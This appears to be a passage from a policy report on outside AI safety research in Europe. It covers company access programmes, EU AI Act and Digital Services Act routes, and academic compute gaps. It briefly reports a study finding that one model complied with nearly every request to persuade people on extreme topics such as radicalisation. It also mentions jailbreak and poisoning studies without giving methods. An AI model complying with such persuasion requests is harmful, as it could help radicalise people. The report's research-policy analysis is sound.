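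Anthropic described a similar credit programme in 2025 for research on AI safety and alignment. It did not include unreleased models. The company also runs a fellowship that gives people funding and mentors to work on questions Anthropic considers a priority. The fellowship has supported more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it, according to Anthropic.

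Selection can be unfair even in programmes open to everyone. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get in, and that outsiders sometimes received no answer. This came from informal discussions in 2024, so it is weak evidence about programmes in 2026. But researchers still have no independent body to turn to if a company rejects their application.

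### What EU law offers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

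The safety chapter, whose text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, provides for two kinds of outside evaluation. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, add three more routes:

| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release (code) | Qualified evaluators whom the company appoints | Access suited to the test, which may include activations, gradients and a version with few safeguards; at least 20 business days for most tests |
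| Testing after release (code) | Evaluators whom the company selects under published criteria | Free use of the most capable public version, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Evaluation by the European Commission (AI Act) | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints | A share in the Commission's own evaluation |
| Data request (Digital Services Act) | Vetted researchers | Data for research on systemic risks |
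| Public data (Digital Services Act) | Other researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that is publicly accessible on the service |

The code offers more than any of the company programmes. Access to activations or gradients would allow white-box studies of commercial models, and a version with few safeguards would show how much the safeguards contribute. The rules for testing after release also include something close to a safe harbour, because the company may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who avoid harm and follow its disclosure procedure. It also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

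But neither the AI Act nor the code gives academics a right of access. The companies choose the evaluators, and the code requires only an "adequate number". A company can skip outside evaluation before release if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed. The protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators a company has selected, so a doctoral student with an ordinary account can't rely on it. xAI, for example, has signed up to these protections for its chosen evaluators, but X's terms forbid everyone else from jailbreaking.

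The Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to demand access to models, only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In June its AI Office was still asking experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Academics have good reason to take part in that discussion, because few university groups will meet the final standard if it requires the security arrangements of a large consultancy.

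The Digital Services Act comes closer to giving researchers a real right of access to data. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI from January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using the same rule to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

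The right covers data, though, and doesn't permit researchers to attack the model. It is also unclear how far it reaches beyond ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that access is subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets. The right to publicly accessible data may not help much either, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. Researchers have little experience to draw on, since the first requests by vetted researchers were only getting under way in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

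### Who sets the research agenda

Supporters of API research argue that it matters most because it tests the systems people use. One example from outside Europe is *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), which returned to an earlier test of whether models would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. New GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without a jailbreak. Tests of Apertus or Qwen could not have revealed this, and Google can act on the finding directly.

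Critics reply that the companies control the research agenda. The companies write the rules on testing, choose who gets access and decide when to retire a model. They also provide some of the funding. The EPFL study acknowledges support from public funders, CSCS and Google, which provided research credits.

There is little sign that the EPFL team softened its results because of this money. Gemini 3 Flash had the worst score of all five models on single harmful requests, and the team published it. Company control seems to matter more when researchers try to explain the results. Carefully planning a conversation doubled Qwen3-Next's harmful score but barely changed Gemini's, and only Google can examine Gemini's internals to find out why.

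Academics can partly overcome this limit by combining access to open weights with access to commercial APIs. A group could use Qwen3-Next's weights to study how the model's internals change as a harmful plan unfolds over several turns, then use the findings to predict which conversations will work on other models. It could test those predictions on Gemini for a few hundred dollars. If the predictions failed, the group would know that its explanation doesn't apply to Gemini, but it would still need Google's help to find the right one.

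## Surveys and measurements of the academic compute gap

Attacks on open-weight models need few GPU hours, while controlled pretraining studies need tens of thousands. How much safety researchers gain from public supercomputers therefore depends on the compute their universities already provide.

### What academics say they have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for one experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days. Better-equipped respondents could keep four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 percent said their institution's cluster could not spread a job over several servers.

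The team recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth for three weeks in April 2024. The survey has no response rate, and academics annoyed about their hardware were probably more likely to answer. The form did not list safety among the research areas. At least one respondent was Swiss and mentioned the GPUs that Alps would soon bring to Swiss universities.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached the same number by a different method in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They collected 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors from 118 institutions. The median paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

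Those figures are incomplete, since only about one paper in six states how many GPUs it used. In 46% of the 140 cases that Hao and colleagues could check, the authors had used more GPUs than their paper indicated, sometimes for experiments they left out. This survey has no response rate either. The category closest to AI safety is "security", which includes attacks and privacy. Those papers had a lower median number of GPUs, but the difference could be due to chance.

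Neither survey treated safety researchers as a separate group or aimed to sample Europe, and no later survey seems to have done either. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), which appeared in November, still relies on the 2024 figures.

### What four GPUs can do

The next table shows how long some of the work described in earlier sections would take on four GPUs as fast as those in Alps, running nonstop.

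| Work | GPU hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on an 8B model, 200 requests | 19 to 380 | 5 hours to 4 days |
| One 1.5B model on 100 billion tokens | 800 | 8 days |
| One 3B model from the EPFL study of comments on values | 6,300 | 9 weeks |
| One 6.9B model from *Deep Ignorance* | 15,632 | 5 months |
| All five 3B models from the EPFL study | 22,700 | 8 months |
| The main pretraining runs of *Deep Ignorance* | 90,000 | 2.6 years |
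| Apertus 70B | 6 million | 171 years |

Everything would take nearly three times as long on A100s, which are more common in universities. The last row is also hypothetical, because four GPUs don't have enough memory to train a 70B model.

A doctoral student with typical hardware can attack an 8B model within a week or two, but can't train several models to compare them. A small Alps grant of 32,000 GPU hours is equivalent to four of its chips for eleven months. That is a big improvement for someone who normally gets them for days, though it is tiny by company standards.

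### Alps and EuroHPC against the company machines

Alps has about 10,752 H100-equivalents, counting each of its chips as roughly one on the scale that EuroHPC uses for its gigafactories. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which Anthropic also uses, at 1.11 million in August 2026.

| Machine or site | H100-equivalents | Compared with Alps |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,400 | 0.5 |
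| Alps | 10,800 | 1 |
| JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine | 24,000 | 2 |
| A large EU gigafactory when it opens (minimum) | 40,000 | 4 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1.11 million | 103 |
| Meta Hyperion, projected for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 344 |

When CSCS inaugurated Alps in September 2024, the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, nine times as many as Alps. The size of the largest data centre has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while Alps has stayed the same size. The gigafactories won't close the gap. If a large one opens in 2028 at its minimum size, it will be about as far behind Hyperion as Alps is behind Colossus 2 now.

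The think tank interface puts the upper limit for a European AI factory at 25,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all 19 factories reached that limit, their combined capacity would be less than half that of Colossus 2.

Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, estimates the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. Alps has about 0.05% of that. EuroHPC had 57,428 GPUs running or on order in January. If each counts as a full H100, which overstates the older ones' performance, EuroHPC and Alps together have about 0.3% of the world total.

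The public sector as a whole has a larger share, but nobody knows exactly how large. In Epoch AI's data on large AI machines, the private share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, which leaves about 20% for the public sector. This 20% is probably too high, because companies, unlike governments, often don't announce their supercomputers. In a separate count of chips, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the public sector had 20%, only 9% would be left for everyone else, including SpaceX and all Chinese companies.

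In the United States, university clusters are growing even more slowly than national ones. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts annual growth at about 18% for universities, 43% for national machines and 78% for industry.

### Apertus against frontier training runs

Training runs are harder to compare because leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 74 times as much as Apertus 70B. A run of that size would take almost five years on the whole of Alps at the efficiency of the Apertus run.

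The models of late 2026 have probably used more compute. If Colossus 2 ran for 90 days at the same efficiency per chip, it would perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, nearly 400 times the Apertus figure. This is the site's potential output, not an estimate for any actual model. The gap is likely to keep growing, since the training compute of notable models has been doubling about every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. At that rate, a public project that trained a model of the same size every year would fall behind by a further factor of about five each year.

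These ratios matter much less for the controlled studies that academics run than for research into how changes in training affect a frontier model. The poisoning study with 72 models would take about 229,000 GPU hours on Alps, and Colossus 2 could supply those in 12 minutes. A company could support this kind of research with almost no disruption to its own work.

### Other public and charitable compute

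Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of the chips used in Alps, and several of the controlled pretraining studies used it. It serves researchers at British institutions, so a group in Zurich or Paris needs a British partner to use it.

The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, suits Europeans better. It funds alignment research in any country, with grants of up to £1 million and access to cloud computing. Unlike Alps and EuroHPC, it supports only safety work, and one application can cover both salaries and compute.

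In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on public machines and commercial clouds. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years. Applicants must be based in the US, so researchers in Europe can benefit only through collaborators based there.

| Route | Reserved for safety? | Open to a European group? |
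|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | No | With a British partner |
| Alignment Project | Yes | Yes |
| NAIRR | No | With an American partner |
| Clusters run by safety charities | Yes | Usually, case by case |

The Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, has run a cluster that safety researchers can use for free, and EleutherAI, also a charity, has offered alignment researchers computing time with little paperwork. These clusters are far smaller than Alps, but researchers don't have to justify work on topics such as jailbreaks to a panel of physicists.

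Companies also give away GPU hours. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* lists Nvidia grants of up to 30,000 H100 hours, almost as much as a small Alps grant. The listed fields are robotics, autonomous vehicles, mobile networks and federated learning, so most language-model safety projects wouldn't qualify.

### Whether compute is the main constraint

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people are scarcer than compute. It reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States. For the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. In the previous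 two years, 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute.

The survey is a poor guide to language-model safety in 2026, though. Only 533 people answered, less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 on the team's contact lists, and all before ChatGPT was released. Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute limits work on foundation models, but thought this affected "a small minority of AI researchers". That minority no longer seems small, since Hao and colleagues found that the share of papers on foundation models at the eight conferences they studied rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

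In a 2022 survey by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, the academics who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it. This may be because people who like large experiments choose fields that need them. CSET warns that new public compute could therefore widen the gap between heavy and light users. The rules for large grants on Alps make this more likely because they favour groups whose code already runs well on the machine.

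The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls unequal access to compute a main driver of the divide in AI research, though it says the concentration of talent also contributes. Two-thirds of the academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues rated their satisfaction with their hardware 3 out of 5 or lower, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they could.

Publication records don't settle whether more computing power leads to better research. Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more GPUs were more likely to be accepted at conferences and were cited more often. But, as they point out, rich universities also have famous professors and better connections. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) is more sceptical, based on language-processing papers. Citations are also a poor measure of safety research, since a failed attempt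 to break a defence may be useful but rarely cited.

#### Engineering skill

Part of the apparent compute shortage is a lack of people who know how to use compute well. Khandelwal and colleagues timed the training of several small models with default settings and then with the best combination of standard techniques, which was 4.3 times faster on average. They estimate that the best combination would cut the time to train a 1-billion-parameter model on four A100s from 41 days to 18.

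The 18-day estimate, which the team based on timing only a few training steps, is hard to believe. Given the team's own figures for the model's training compute and the chip's peak speed, the GPUs would have to run at about 98% of their theoretical maximum to finish that quickly. Zhang and colleagues reached 35% in their poisoning study. But even a twofold speed-up would help as much as doubling a grant, and achieving it takes only someone who knows which settings to change.

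Running AI on a supercomputer brings its own problems. Taborsky, Colonnelli and colleagues (2025) describe such problems in three case studies, one of which involved training language models across three EuroHPC systems.

Few groups have said publicly what held them back once they had a large allocation. The main exception is the Apertus team, which was short of both engineering capacity and compute despite having highly skilled engineers and millions of GPU hours. It relied on CSCS engineers to rewrite part of its software, and it cut short the training of the 70B version 1.5 to save compute.

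#### Money and people

When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, respondents chose grant funding most often (325 people), ahead of compute (268), data (238) and technical staff (148). A grant can pay for compute as well as salaries, so this is partly a preference for flexibility.

By a rough estimate, the Alps grants are worth much more in compute than in staff funding. In 2024, reserving a server with eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU hour, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. At that price, a grant of 500,000 GPU hours is worth about $930,000, and more in practice because the chips in Alps are faster. The Swiss AI Initiative caps staff funding at 200,000 francs. A group that lacks a good research engineer will find it easier to get a million dollars' worth of compute than to hire an engineer.

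A six-month allocation can cover a typical foundation-model paper if the group is ready on the first day, since such projects took about five months on average in the survey by Hao and colleagues. Keeping researchers for longer than one paper is harder. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. More GPUs might not keep them in academia, since most academics in the CSET survey did not name compute as a major reason they might leave.

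#### Access to frontier models

People who test the newest models often lack time and permission more than hardware. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single API connection and soon reach its usage limit. Compute is a problem too, because larger tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build.

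A shortage of compute stops a typical university group from running a controlled pretraining study, while engineering skill determines how many models the group can train with a grant. Lack of access matters most for testing the newest models.

### Why surveys of need mislead

Surveys that ask academics whether they want more compute overstate how much they would use, because they present the hours as free and don't mention the months of work needed to use them. Many European academics presumably wanted more GPUs in 2024, yet EuroHPC's call for academic AI projects seems to have had computing time left over.

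A full supercomputer can be misleading in the same way, because one very large project can fill it even if most laboratories have no plans to use it. Schulthess told Netzwoche that Alps was full from the start, in particular because of the pretraining of Apertus.

The same surveys can also understate the effect of supply, because researchers adapt to what they have. One respondent to Gelles and colleagues reported "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher never rejects a project for lack of compute, and so looks unconstrained. Surveys of academics also miss people who left to train large models at companies. Suppose ten doctoral students want to study pretraining, six go to companies and three switch to testing chatbots. A survey of the four who stayed in academia would find only one who needs a supercomputer. *Future of compute review*,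 a submission to a British government review, argues that academics have substantial hidden demand of this kind, and that meeting it would improve scrutiny of companies' research.

Adding computing capacity probably has a small effect on research at first and a larger one once students start to choose topics that the new machines make possible. A survey taken soon after a machine opens would miss most of the effect.

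EuroHPC could measure how access to compute affects academic research without running a survey. Its academic AI call awards time in the order applications arrive, so when a machine fills up, the last group to get time and the first to miss out may have applied only a few days apart. Comparing what such groups publish over the next two or three years would show how much difference the compute made and whether any of them used it for safety research. EuroHPC already has the list of applicants, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.
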